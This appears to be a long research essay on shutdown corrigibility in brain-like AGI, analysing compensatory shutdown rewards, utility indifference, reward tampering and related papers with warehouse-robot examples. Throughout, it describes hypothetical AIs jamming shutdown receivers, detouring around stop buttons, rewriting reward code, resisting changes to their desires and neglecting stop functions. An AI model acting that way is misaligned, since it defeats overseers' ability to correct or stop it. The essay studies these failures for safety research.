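*"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that difficulties like these are a sign of worse ones to come, because obstacles in toy models probably reflect messier obstacles in real systems. This seems right for bets on shutdown, because the conflict does not depend on how simple the model is. The coin-and-arm result is weaker evidence, since it comes from one way of calculating the correction and goes away when the calculation uses what the agent has since learned.

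## Computing the correction inside a reward module

The reward module of a brain-like AGI can compute the correction only if its connections to the learned part let it get an estimate of the value of the lost future.

### What passes between the two parts

In Byrnes's model of motivation, the learned part produces one thought after another, and each can be a plan, a memory or an interpretation of what the animal sees. Learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, score each thought. One predicts whether a sweet taste is coming, another whether the animal will get goosebumps. The critic is the predictor that estimates how good the thought is overall.

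Byrnes calls the resulting set of numbers a scorecard. It allows simple hand-written code to respond to thoughts that the code cannot interpret. For example, the code cannot recognise the idea of eating a cake, but it can process a high number on the line for sweet tastes. In an AGI, the designers would decide what each line is supposed to predict, and training would determine how the predictor calculates its number.

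The module also has its own sensors, just as an animal's brainstem receives signals about pain, hunger and taste. For the parcel-counting robot, the designers might connect the module to the parcel scanner, the battery gauge and the button's receiver. The module uses the scorecard and the sensors to compute a final score for the current thought. If the score is high, the thought persists and starts to control the robot's movements. If it is low, the learned part drops the thought and produces another. The module also sends each predictor the number it should have produced, and the predictor learns from its error.

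For most thoughts the module has no evidence of its own. In the fifth post of his series, *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes describes feeling cold and going upstairs to put on a sweater. Nothing good has happened yet during the thirty seconds this takes, but he keeps climbing because his brainstem uses the critic's positive estimate as the final score. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode". Once the sweater is on, the brainstem detects warmth and replaces the estimate with a score based on its own evidence, which he calls "override mode". These overrides ultimately keep the critic accurate.

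The critic can learn from very few examples because the idea of getting the sweater is in his head from the bottom of the stairs until the sweater is on, so the critic only has to connect that idea with the warmth. A robot could learn about its button just as quickly if it already has the idea "someone is about to stop me" when the supervisor crosses the room. One or two presses may then be enough to attach a value to that idea.

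The module can also override the critic by combining a sensor reading with another line of the scorecard. When an animal is short of salt, the critic may predict something unpleasant while a different predictor signals that a salty taste is coming. The brainstem then treats the situation as promising, whatever the critic's estimate. A shutdown correction would be a rule of this kind, combining a sensor reading (the button press) with a number from the learned part.

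### A number the module cannot check

Suppose the supervisor presses the button at noon. The module detects the press directly and has a record of how many parcels have passed the scanner. It has no information about the lorry due at one o'clock with 200 parcels, because lorries and delivery times are concepts in the learned world model. The critic's estimate does reflect the lorry, since the predictors take the whole activity of the learned part as input. The estimate might be 200 on a busy day and 60 on a slow one. A correction based on that estimate would adjust to the day, unlike a fixed shutdown reward, and the designers wouldn't have to define a lorry.

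The drawback is that the hand-written code sets the reward using a learned number. Normally the module can correct such a number later. In Byrnes's simplest example, a predictor triggers the production of digestive enzymes. If it keeps doing so and no food arrives, the brainstem overrides it and stops production. After a button press, the rest of the day's parcels never reach the scanner, so no override can correct an estimate of 200 that should have been 120.

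The module might at least be able to detect that an estimate is unreliable. Byrnes suggests that a predictor could output a probability distribution, and that a wide spread would be one sign that the AGI is in a situation its training did not cover. But the module can't work out the right number from a wide spread.

The module also has to read the critic's estimate at the right time, because noticing the press changes the robot's thoughts and therefore the estimate. The module would need to keep a short record of recent estimates and use one from just before the signal arrived.

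### Deriving the payment

The derivation that follows is new, and nobody has tested it on a running system. It starts from the textbook formula for the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward outlook after an event and the outlook before it:

prediction error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the module issues at this step, and V(now) and V(next) are the critic's estimates before and after the event. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later reward count for less. A positive error strengthens whatever led up to the event, and a negative error weakens it.

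In a simple example with γ = 1, a robot's critic estimates 100 points of reward for the rest of the day. When someone presses the button, the robot switches off and receives no more reward, so the error is 0 + 0 − 100 = −100. This weakens everything that led up to the press, including the robot's habit of letting the supervisor walk up to the button. If the module gives a reward of 100 points at the press, the error is 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and the press neither strengthens nor weakens anything.

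The state after a press may have some value too. Suppose the robot parks itself in its bay after a press, and the module gives it 20 points for parking tidily. A payment of 100 would now produce an error of 100 + 20 − 100 = +20, and the robot would learn to get itself stopped. In general, the payment is

C = V(now) − γV(off) − r,

where V(off) is the critic's estimate for the shutdown state and r is any ordinary reward that arrives in the same step. For the robot that parks, C is 80. If the designers had made the shutdown state worth 130, C would be −30, and the module would have to charge the robot for a press.

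The payment has the same structure as the original formula, and the closest published rule is the one in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*.

The correction should equal the value of carrying on, whereas V(now) averages over everything that might happen next, including a press. Once the correction is in place, though, learning can bring V(now) up to the right value. Suppose a day without a press brings a reward of 100, and someone has pressed the button on 30% of days with no correction, so the critic has settled at 0.7 × 100 = 70. When the designers introduce the correction, the first press gives a reward of only 70. After that, presses leave the estimate unchanged, while each day without a press brings 100 and raises it. The estimate stops rising when V = 0.3V + 0.7 × 100, which gives V = 100, the value of a day without a press. If someone presses the button every day, nothing raises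 the estimate and the correction stays at 70.

Designers could avoid this circularity by adding a second predictor. It would learn to predict all reward except the reward given for shutdown, and its training would pause at every press so that no press would lower its estimate. It would still need some days without a press to learn from. Byrnes thinks there may be room for very many predictors. He says ten million of them might add only 1% to the computation an AGI needs, though he doesn't claim to know.

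The module could also skip the critic's update when the button is pressed, instead of adding a compensating reward. Byrnes thinks that brains sometimes do this. If a phone alarm interrupts someone who is wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation, the alarm is no evidence about whether that step is a good idea, and he suggests that the brain briefly sets its learning rate to zero. Doing the same at a press would protect the critic's estimate as well as a compensating reward that brings the error to zero. The two methods differ for a robot that plans ahead. If the robot expects a compensating reward, a plan that ends in a press is worth as much to it as one that does not. If the module only skips the update, the robot can still predict from its world model that no reward will arrive after a press, so it has a reason to avoid one.

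### When value is not a running total

The derivation treats value as the sum of future rewards, as work on reinforcement learning almost always does. Byrnes thinks brains do something different. In the July 2024 version of *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, he contrasts this "summation" design with a "switch" design, in which the critic predicts the next override, whenever it comes. One of his reasons is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. He suspects that brains use neither design exactly, but something closer to the switch. The two designs are equivalent when the only reward comes at the end, as it does for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

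In the switch design, reward sets the target for the critic's estimate at that moment and already takes the future into account, so adding a correction on top of the estimate makes no sense. When the button is pressed, the module would instead override the critic with the estimate from just before the press. For the robot that parks, it would issue 100, without subtracting the 20 points for parking. It would also have to hold the score at 100 until learning stops. If it went back to using the critic's current estimate, the score would drop to 20 as the robot parked, and the learning rule would then lower the earlier estimate.

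Confusing the two designs would put the correction off by 20 points. An override of 80 in a switch design would make a press a 20-point loss, and an added reward of 100 in a summation design would make it a 20-point gain.

Both designs have a weakness that doesn't appear in the textbook formula. In textbooks, the critic's estimate depends on the situation the agent is in. In Byrnes's model, it also depends on what the agent is thinking about, just as someone can like or dislike golf depending on how they think about it. A robot that happens to picture full shelves as the supervisor reaches for the button might have an estimate of 150 instead of 100. On an ordinary day, the scanner would then register fewer parcels than that, and the critic would learn that the thought was too hopeful. If the module gives a reward of 150 when the button is pressed, the critic doesn't learn this, and the hopeful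 thought becomes stronger. Using the average estimate from the last few minutes would reduce the effect.

### Paying at the button and paying for the detour

A correction based on V(now) compensates the robot for what it loses from the moment of the press, but not for coming within reach of the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that this gap can matter a lot. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) describes an AI system that does not know what a human values and learns about it from the human's instructions.

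In Carey's game, the system can carry out a plan that is either mildly good or very bad for the human, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the system scores the very bad outcome as excellent. In 5% of cases, the plan is harmful and the system is faulty. The human then loses 50 points, which outweighs everything they could gain in the other cases. A stop button that the system must obey makes the game worth playing. The human orders a safe alternative, worth 1 point, and presses the button if the system ignores the order, which earns them 0.9 points on average.

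Carey then adds a detour that leads to the same outcomes but never passes through the state where the button works. To remove the system's reason for taking it, the designers give the system a reward for shutting down equal to what it would expect to receive once it has reached the button. If the detour yields slightly less reward than the direct route, the system goes past the button and the human still gets 0.9 points. If the detour yields slightly more, the system takes it, and no strategy gives the human a positive result on average. Carey argues that this could easily happen, because the system might find another use for the button's physical parts or computing resources. The same reasoning applies to a system that can remove its own ability to shut down, or build a subagent without a button.

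For the parcel robot, the detour might be a second aisle that the button's radio signal does not reach. Suppose the robot expects 100 points if it works in the open aisle and 101 in the shielded one, and the button has a 30% chance of being pressed if the robot works in the open aisle. The table shows three ways to reward the robot, with calculations that go beyond Carey's game.

| Payment | Open aisle, press | Open aisle, no press | Open aisle on average | Shielded aisle |
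|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at a press | 100 | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 101 at a press | 101 | 100 | 100.3 | 101 |
| 1 on entering the open aisle, 100 at a press | 101 | 101 | 101 | 101 |

The first row uses the correction from the derivation. It makes the robot indifferent to a press once it is in the open aisle, but the robot prefers the shielded aisle. The second row, the alternative that Carey considers, gives the robot what it would have got if it had never come within reach of the button. This would produce a tie if a press were certain. With a 30% chance of a press, the robot still prefers the shielded aisle, and if it enters the open one, it gains a point by getting itself stopped. Only the correction in the third row makes all the outcomes equal, because it compensates the robot for exposing itself to the button as well as for the press.

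That extra point would be hard to compute inside the module. The receiver can detect when the robot enters an area with a signal, so the module could determine when to add the reward, but the amount depends on the aisle that the robot did not take. The critic may well have scored that option, since in Byrnes's model an animal at a fork thinks of each path in turn and follows the one that scores better. The module receives both scores, but the scorecard doesn't show which thought is a plan to get out of the button's reach unless the designers have trained a predictor for that.

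Even if the correction is exact, a system with no preference between its options has no defined choice, as Carey points out. The designers could have it follow the human's wishes whenever options tie. But shutting down would then always tie with the best alternative, so the system would defer to the human at every point where it could shut down, and lose the autonomy the designers wanted it to have. Carey leaves this unsolved. In a system with a learned critic, exact ties would be rare, and small errors in the estimates would decide which aisle the robot took.

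The gap between the two rewards can be much larger than a point. Suppose the supervisor always calls the robot to the charging bay before stopping it, and the robot expects only 40 more points that day once it gets there, compared with 100 on the warehouse floor. The module gives it 40 points when the button is pressed, so the robot has lost 60 by coming when called. It would learn to ignore the call, even though the reward at the button press is correct. The designers could fix this by treating the call as the start of the shutdown and giving 60 points when it arrives. A radio signal that works everywhere and needs no preliminary steps would leave fewer gaps of this kind.

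### What the designers must supply

Reading the critic's estimate gives the module one ingredient of the correction. The designers have to supply four more:

1. a press signal that reaches the module reliably;
2. a definition of shutdown, including when it begins and when it is complete;
3. a common scale for reward and value;
4. a payment that arrives before learning stops.

The module helps most with the press signal. A language model usually receives a request to stop as text, which it has to interpret and may not treat as genuine. A reward module can receive the signal on a dedicated wire, and it can also carry out the stop. Designers could write code that cuts power to the robot's motors when the button is pressed, whatever the learned part is planning, just as the mouse's inborn circuit makes it run without involving the cortex. Operators can also force a language model to stop by ending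 the program that runs it, but in the brain-like system the code that detects the press also controls the reward.

Carey argues for a small shutdown module of this kind, with code simple enough for people to verify. It should be able to override the system's actions, and the system should have no reason to remove, damage or ignore it and a slight reason to keep it. All this should hold even if the programmers have made serious mistakes elsewhere, such as in the reward function. The code that cuts the motors could meet the first condition. The correction is supposed to help with the others, but it depends on the critic, which is learned and far too large for people to verify line by line. If the critic were faulty, the forced stop would still work, but the robot would have a reason to avoid it.

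The module is little help in defining shutdown. It can detect that the motors have stopped and the robot is in its bay, but not that an AGI has left a program running on another company's server, because that fact appears only in the learned world model. Designers of language models face the same problem.

The correction has to be on the same scale as the critic's estimate. Suppose the robot handles one parcel a minute for one point each, six hours of work remain, and γ is 0.99 per minute. There are 360 parcels left, but the critic's estimate is only about 97 points because it discounts later reward. A designer who compensated the robot with one point for every lost parcel would give it about 263 points too many, and the robot would try to get itself stopped. A correction taken from the critic is already on the right scale, but it can still go wrong if the module transforms reward before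 using it. Byrnes suggests giving each predictor's score diminishing returns before adding the scores up, so that an AGI cannot make up for a terrible safety score with an excellent one elsewhere. A shutdown correction that went through the same function would shrink. A limit on reward per step would have a similar effect. If the module can issue at most 10 points per step, a correction of 100 points takes ten steps. A language model in ordinary use computes no reward, so it has no reward scale for a correction to match.

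The correction also has to arrive while the learned part can still change. In Byrnes's toy circuit, a predictor compares its output with a signal that arrives about 0.3 seconds later. If the button cut all power at once, the robot would stop before the correction could have any effect. The module should therefore stop the motors first, issue the correction, let the learning update finish and then switch off the rest. Because a brain-like AGI would still be learning, the module could apply the correction at every press. A company could include shutdown corrections in a language model's training, but a correction at an actual press would come too late to change the model.

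## Whether a corrected reward changes what the agent wants

Even a correction that arrives on time and in the right amount changes only the robot's reward. Armstrong's correction edits the utility function, so it affects the agent's next decision. An edit to the reward code doesn't change what the robot wants until a rewarded event occurs.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning processes in a brain-like AGI. One learns facts from the senses and finds plans that suit the AGI's current desires. The other adjusts those desires to match reward. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches a person a fact without changing what they want, while trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. If designers install a shutdown correction overnight and tell a robot built this way about it in the morning, the robot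 learns a fact. That fact may change its decisions, but only if the robot already wants something the correction provides.

The module has to deliver the reward to change the robot's desires. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes compares this to addiction, since people get hooked on a drug by taking it, not by hearing that it exists. The critic learns quickly, so a few rewards may be enough.

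But the robot also makes plans before it first receives the corrected reward. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes explains that complex plans generally depend on the critic's evaluation, which reflects past reward, and that the reward function updates the critic after the AGI has carried out the plan. If the AGI plans to copy itself out of the laboratory or edit its own reward function, the update comes too late. The same is true of jamming the shutdown button, because the robot then never experiences a button press with the corrected reward.

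### Three robots and one press

The effect of the correction therefore depends on what the robot already wants. For example, the warehouse robot handles 100 parcels in a full day, 50 if someone presses the shutdown button at noon (a 40% chance), and 95 if it jams the receiver. The module issues one point per parcel and, after the designers install the correction, 50 points for a press at noon.

Suppose training has produced three versions of this robot. The first wants points, and the second wants parcels on shelves. The third wants parcels on shelves but also wants its supervisors to remain able to stop it, which it values as much as 20 parcels. The table shows how much each robot values its options, in points or parcels, before it has experienced a corrected press.

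| What the robot wants | Leaving the button alone, no correction | Leaving the button alone, with correction | Jamming the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 80 | 100 | 95 |
| Parcels | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Parcels and human control | 100 | 100 | 95 |

The correction changes only the decision of the robot that wants points. With or without it, the robot that wants parcels jams the receiver, and the robot that also wants human control leaves the receiver alone.

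### A robot that wants points

For the robot that wants points, the reward function serves as a utility function, so Armstrong's arithmetic applies. But it matters which points the robot wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an AI that wants reward in its current training episode from one that wants the discounted sum of future rewards that reinforces its current action. Extra reward given after the episode ended would be worthless to the first AI. The essay also describes an AI that wants to be selected for deployment and would give up reward for that. Extra reward would not compensate that AI for a shutdown that ended its influence.

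Some published designs depend on the AI wanting reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) scores each action by the reward the agent could expect if it took that action and rejected any update to its goal, and adds a small bonus if it accepts updates. If the agent can reject updates without giving anything up, it then has no reason to use resources to prevent them. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* recommends this approach but points out that it only works if the AI maximises its reward.

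The table omits one of the agent's options, taking over the reward module. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that maximises the reward it receives may have a reason to tamper with the code that computes it, unless that code already gives the maximum reward in every situation. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects this. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. The best strategy for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything.

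The warehouse robot could do something similar by editing the module to issue a million points per parcel. The correction does not discourage this, because it makes pressing and not pressing the button equally rewarding but does not affect how either compares with rewriting the module. The correction might not even keep the robot indifferent to the button after the edit. If the supervisors responded by restoring the original code and then pressing the button, the restored module would issue 50 points for the press, and the robot would lose the millions it could have received from the edited module.

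*Reward button alignment* shows that an AGI could have the same motive without wanting reward itself. Byrnes imagines programmers who first remove or weaken any competing rewards, then connect the reward function to a red button on a wall. They press it a few times while the AGI watches, then promise to press it again in return for useful work. The press is easy to notice and comes just before the reward, so he expects the AGI to end up wanting people to press the button. He compares this to wanting to eat when hungry, which is also different from wanting reward, and thinks the AGI would probably not want reward itself.

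Byrnes also thinks the programmers could get a lot of work out of such an AGI. They might offer it $100,000 in seed capital and promise that if it makes a billion dollars, they will press the button after a year of checks for fraud. But he calls the plan terrible, because the AGI would seize the button if it could, and would probably want to wipe out most or all humans to stop them from interfering. One commenter doubts that the AGI's desire would stay fixed on the button, since human addicts sometimes want to stop wanting the drug or to find a better one. Byrnes replies that addicts have many other drives, which the programmers would have removed from the AGI, and that an AGI that keeps learning would soon find other buttons disappointing.

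Unlike a treat, a shutdown correction is meant to match the reward the robot already expected, so it should not create this kind of craving if the amount is right. But both rewards depend on equipment that the AGI could take over.

Designers could add a penalty for tampering. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues this would teach the AGI to avoid getting caught. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, and says this covers almost every reward function in the research literature. The shutdown correction isn't purely behaviourist, because the critic's estimate determines the amount. But only an actual press triggers it, and a penalty for tampering would similarly depend on detection, so the module couldn't distinguish successful secret tampering from honest work.

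One objection Byrnes considers is that designers could set traps, tempting the AGI to break the rules and penalising it when it does. He compares the AGI to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape. If a riot leaves the front door open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail without making him want to stay. Another objection is that learning favours simple rules, and "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that existing programs learn exceptions when these help to predict reward. In Pac-Man, for example, a program can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

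He admits that his argument isn't conclusive, since learning algorithms do not generally find the highest-scoring strategy. It is therefore somewhat uncertain what an AGI would come to want from a penalty like this. There is much less doubt about a robot that already wants points, because it would receive no penalty for undetected tampering.

### A robot that wants parcels

The robot that wants parcels came to want them because the module once issued points for them. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that a brain-like AGI's reasons for carrying out a plan ultimately come from its current and past reward. That explains why the robot wants parcels, but it doesn't make the robot want points. Getting fifty points at noon doesn't put any parcels on the shelves, so the robot still jams the receiver.

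Experience of corrected presses could change this. Each one would be evidence to the critic that being stopped is worth as much as carrying on, and eventually the robot might value leaving the button alone at 100 instead of 80. It would then stop jamming the receiver. However, a robot that understood its own training could predict that this change would reduce the number of parcels it shelves, from 95 a day when it jams the receiver to an average of 80 when it leaves the button alone. Because the robot currently wants parcels, it would count learning from corrected presses as a loss of 15 parcels a day.

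Byrnes gives the example of a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses, however good he would feel afterwards, because he wants the campaign to succeed and the drug would stop him working on it. Similarly, Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration", in which an agent avoids situations that would change its desires. An AGI could also protect its desires more directly, for example by changing its own learning rates or building a successor that learns differently.

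Byrnes considers an agent's preference for keeping its current desires a strong default rather than a certainty. People with long-term projects often accept that their desires will change as they age, and may be glad of it. An AGI could likewise have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek some kinds of change. In the comments on *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes says that advanced AGIs will almost definitely prefer to keep their current values, even when changing them would bring more reward. He supports this with arguments and human examples rather than experiments, but the examples do show that a learning system can understand that something would be rewarding and still avoid it.

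The comments also discuss an earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, in which a trainer rewards an AI each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI comes to value tidying up and avoids the reward button because pressing it would change its values. Byrnes thinks this is consistent with his own essay. The earlier essay argues that not every AI will want its reward button pressed, and he claims that programmers can build one that does if they want to. The tidy AI is the more worrying case for shutdown because extra reward can't persuade it to cooperate, although it also has no interest in seizing the reward module to get more reward.

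Designers could reduce this resistance by installing the correction before the robot has firm desires to protect or understands how training changes them. But training would still have to teach it that being stopped is as good as carrying on, including in situations that training did not cover.

### Agents that judge the future by today's reward

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar split among agents that plan with their reward function. At each step, an ordinary reward-maximising agent tries to maximise the reward it will receive in future, whatever code computes it by then. They contrast this with a design they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the agent uses its current reward function to judge all the futures it imagines. If R(S; θ) is the reward for state S under a reward function with settings θ, the two designs maximise different sums over future times t:

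- the ordinary agent adds up R(S_t; θ_t), using whatever settings will be in place at time t;
- the agent with the current-reward design adds up R(S_t; θ_now), using today's settings throughout.

The ordinary agent is attracted to rewriting the reward code to issue a million points, but the other agent isn't, because it judges the rewritten future by the old code.

This solves one problem, but an agent of the second design may collect rocks today and, after the user corrects its reward function, remove them tomorrow to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways for the agent to deal with this.

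An agent that considers later changes to its reward function predicts that a new one would make it act differently, so it tries to keep the old one. In the grid, it avoids the user and the tiles and continues to collect rocks. If the agent ignores later changes, it plans as though it would always act on today's reward function, so it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles. The user corrects its reward function when the agent passes, and the agent then collects diamonds.

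For both agents, these results assume that the reward function does not affect the world directly, as it would if others could read it and changed how they treated the agent. They also assume that the function scores only the state of the world, not its own future settings. For the agent that considers changes, the reward function must also reveal nothing about how the world will develop. Otherwise, that agent might alter its code just to learn something from the user's reaction.

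A brain-like planner resembles the agent that considers later changes. Byrnes explains in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* that such a planner judges an imagined future by its current desires. He says that if a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, he would not make himself believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he judges that plan by what he values now. The planner's world model would also include the planner itself, so it could predict how a change in its desires would change its behaviour.

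However, Everitt and colleagues' agents judge plans by the reward code, whereas a brain-like planner mostly judges them by a learned critic, which may disagree with the code. If one of their agents considers later changes to its reward function, it wants to keep the current one. A brain-like AGI would want to keep its current desires, which might give it a reason to change the reward code. Byrnes points out that people do something like this when they take disulfiram to avoid drinking or naltrexone to avoid opioids. The robot that wants parcels might delete the shutdown correction for the same reason.

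To make the planner ignore later changes instead, engineers would have to stop it from using what its world model has learned about its own future desires, while leaving the rest of its foresight intact. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that whether an agent ignores later changes depends on its learning rule. Some versions of Sarsa, an algorithm that learns the value of what the agent actually does, may take later changes into account, while Q-learning, which learns the value of the best available action, may ignore them. Neither algorithm includes a planner that can reason about its own training, so these analyses are weak evidence about a system that has one.

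Ignoring reward changes would also solve only part of the problem. The robot that wants parcels would stop resisting edits to its reward code, because it would no longer predict that they would lead to 15 fewer parcels a day. But it would still jam the receiver, because being switched off at noon means fewer parcels regardless of how its reward function changes. To remove that motive too, the planner would have to ignore the shutdown itself.

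### A robot that wants humans in control

The robot that values human control would leave the button alone even without the correction. Jamming the receiver would gain it 15 parcels a day, but it values its supervisors' control at 20. It would give up as many as 20 parcels to keep the button working, so it has a reason, which utility indifference does not provide, to repair a broken receiver.

*Reward Function Design* includes a proposal by Byrnes for an AGI that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, that there will be lots of paperclips and that "the humans will remain in control", and then combines the scores. He stresses that the second idea concerns the whole course of events, not just its end. A plan to take power now and return it in a century would satisfy a desire that humans end up in control, but not a desire that they remain in control. In this proposal, keeping humans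 in control is one of several things the AGI desires, unlike in designs that train it as the only goal.

The shutdown correction would not make the robot willing to be stopped, since it adds the same amount of reward whether the robot helped the supervisor reach the button or tried to stop her and failed. But it might help preserve that willingness, because uncorrected presses could gradually weaken it.

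The harder problem is how the robot decides what counts as human control. A concept in a learned world model is a bundle of associations, which change as the robot learns more. Suppose it finds that a shift rota keeps supervisors too busy to think about stopping it. This fits some of its associations with human control, since the button works and nobody has been deceived, but fits others badly, since the supervisors are unlikely to use the button. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person unsure about such a case would consult their social instincts, but an AGI without those instincts could settle it almost at random.

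Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that avoids some of this. It tries to maximise the reward function its user intends, which it doesn't know, and treats what the user tells it as evidence about that function. In the grid, it goes to the user as soon as possible to find out whether to collect diamonds, provided it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy. But designers have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to their wishes. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It might also force the user to answer questions. A brain-like AGI would need to learn a comparable desire, and no known reward code reliably produces one.

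Byrnes has become less hopeful about this route. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers an AGI that wants to be a helpful assistant to whoever is using it. He expects a desire for immediate approval to produce flattery and a desire for eventual approval to produce brainwashing. He concludes that this AGI would be harder to achieve than the one he now tentatively prefers, which wants to find out the truth and tell people about it even when they disagree. His argument does not rule out a robot that cares whether its off switch works. That desire is narrower than helpfulness, but it also depends on a learned concept.

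### Correcting an imagined press

The best reply to all this is that the module in Byrnes's model also scores thoughts, so it could correct how appealing an imagined button press is while the robot is still choosing a plan. This would bring the correction much closer to Armstrong's, which also changes how the agent compares its options.

Human brains may already work in a similar way. Byrnes says people can get a reward "merely by thinking", for instance on realising that a confusing remark they heard an hour ago was a compliment. In his explanation, inborn circuits can detect a large spider in view, but not one that a person only believes to be nearby. But a predictor trained on visible spiders also responds to the thought of a hidden one, because the two situations share many associations. Its response then triggers real negative reward. Without this mechanism, people who saw a spider would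 learn to close their eyes to feel better.

This shutdown version is an extrapolation from his model. Designers train a predictor on the signal from the receiver. When the robot considers a plan, the predictor estimates how likely the plan is to include a button press, and the module adds that fraction of the 50 points to the plan's score. For the robot that wants parcels, the critic scores leaving the button alone at 80. The predictor outputs 0.4, so the module adds 20, for a total of 100. Jamming the receiver scores 95, so the robot leaves the button alone, even though it wants parcels and doesn't care about points.

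This depends on the predictor being fairly accurate. With these numbers, the robot leaves the button alone only if the predictor's output is above 0.3. If the output is 0.2 instead of 0.4, leaving the button alone scores only 90 and the robot jams the receiver. A plan to jam the receiver also resembles a button press, since it involves the same button, supervisor and time of day. A predictor that responds to such similarities might output 0.4 for the jamming plan too, raising its score to 115. This kind of generalisation, which also makes people fear a hidden spider, would then reward the robot for sabotage. The predictor therefore has to recognise a plan's outcome as well as its subject.

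A world model learned from experience does not come with labels showing which of its variables represent a button press. In a reply to a comment on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that mathematical proposals usually skip working out which learned variables represent a human, a shutdown switch or a human's desires. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* raises the same difficulty about human flourishing, because the activity that programmers have identified might represent flourishing or just a person saying the words "human flourishing" in a video. A press is an easier case because the receiver reliably detects real ones. But the receiver does not label imagined presses, so the module cannot use it to determine whether a plan for next Tuesday includes one.

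The designers also have to decide when the predictor should learn. If it learns all the time, it will gradually stop responding to imagined presses, because no signal follows them. Byrnes thinks human brains avoid this in the case of compassion, using a predictor that learns to recognise other people only when they are present, but still responds when someone just thinks about them. A press predictor could similarly learn only while the supervisor is at the button. But then nothing would correct a false response to a jamming plan that the robot thought of elsewhere, just as someone with a phobia may stay afraid of harmless spiders after thousands of encounters. The meaning of what the predictor has learned could also shift as the world model changes. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable in the general case and has no solution.

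Programmers might instead inspect the world model and label the relevant concepts themselves. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes tentatively prefers this for human emotions. He thinks writing the concepts by hand would probably fail, because most of their meaning lies in their connections to everything else the AGI has learned. For shutdown, programmers would need to find the concept of a button press, distinguish it from the concept of a prevented press, and keep both labels accurate as the AGI kept learning.

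Programmers who could do that would have less need for the correction. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* proposes finding a concept in the world model and editing the critic so that the AGI strongly desires it. If programmers could find the concept of humans staying in control, they could try to make the AGI want that directly. If that worked, the AGI would leave the button alone without a compensating reward.

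## Why an indifferent agent does not protect its button, and proposed repairs

An agent with an exact correction has no reason to protect its shutdown button, unlike a robot that wants humans in control. It gives up nothing either to prevent a press or to make sure that a press will work.

### The machines on the building site

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an agent starting a construction project. The agent will write the software that controls all the heavy machinery. It could write this software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but doing so takes a little extra time and computing power.

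Suppose the project is worth 100 points of task utility with the stop function and 100.1 without it. Shutdown utility is 0 if everything halts after a press and −1,000 if the cranes keep swinging. The correction is still the expected task utility without a press minus the expected shutdown utility with one.

| Software | Task utility if no press | Shutdown utility if press | Correction | Total if press |
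|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stop function | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Without stop function | 100.1 | −1,000 | 1,100.1 | 100.1 |

The agent gains 0.1 by leaving out the stop function, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves it out. The correction has grown by 1,000.1, which cancels the whole loss and adds the 0.1 that the agent would have gained without a press. In general, the agent accepts any loss in shutdown utility in exchange for any gain in task utility, however small (Theorem 6 in the 2015 paper). After a press it would still try to shut down as well as it could, but the cranes would not respond.

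The agent neglects its button because the designers required it to behave, until the press, exactly like a task maximiser that expects no press. Such a maximiser would leave out the stop function to gain 0.1 points, so any formula that makes the agent match it exactly will make the agent do the same. Soares and colleagues conclude that requiring the agent to build only obedient subagents conflicts with requiring it to maximise task utility in all other respects. They leave open how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping its shutdown behaviour intact. Unlimited effort would be a bad answer, because the agent might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They expect this neglect of the button to be harder to fix than the coin-and-arm scheme, since compensation for lost shutdown utility is central to the method.

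The agent treats the button's own parts the same way. If the cable to the parcel robot's receiver frays and mending it would take as long as shelving one parcel, the robot leaves it frayed. If the cable takes up space where one more parcel would fit, the robot pulls it out. It does this to make room for the parcel, not to avoid shutdown, but the supervisor can no longer use the button.

### Deleting the correction

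An indifferent agent has no more reason to protect the correction than to protect the button. As a safeguard, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest leaving a small fraction ε of the new reward unsubtracted. This would also help with subagents, though they do not apply it to that case.

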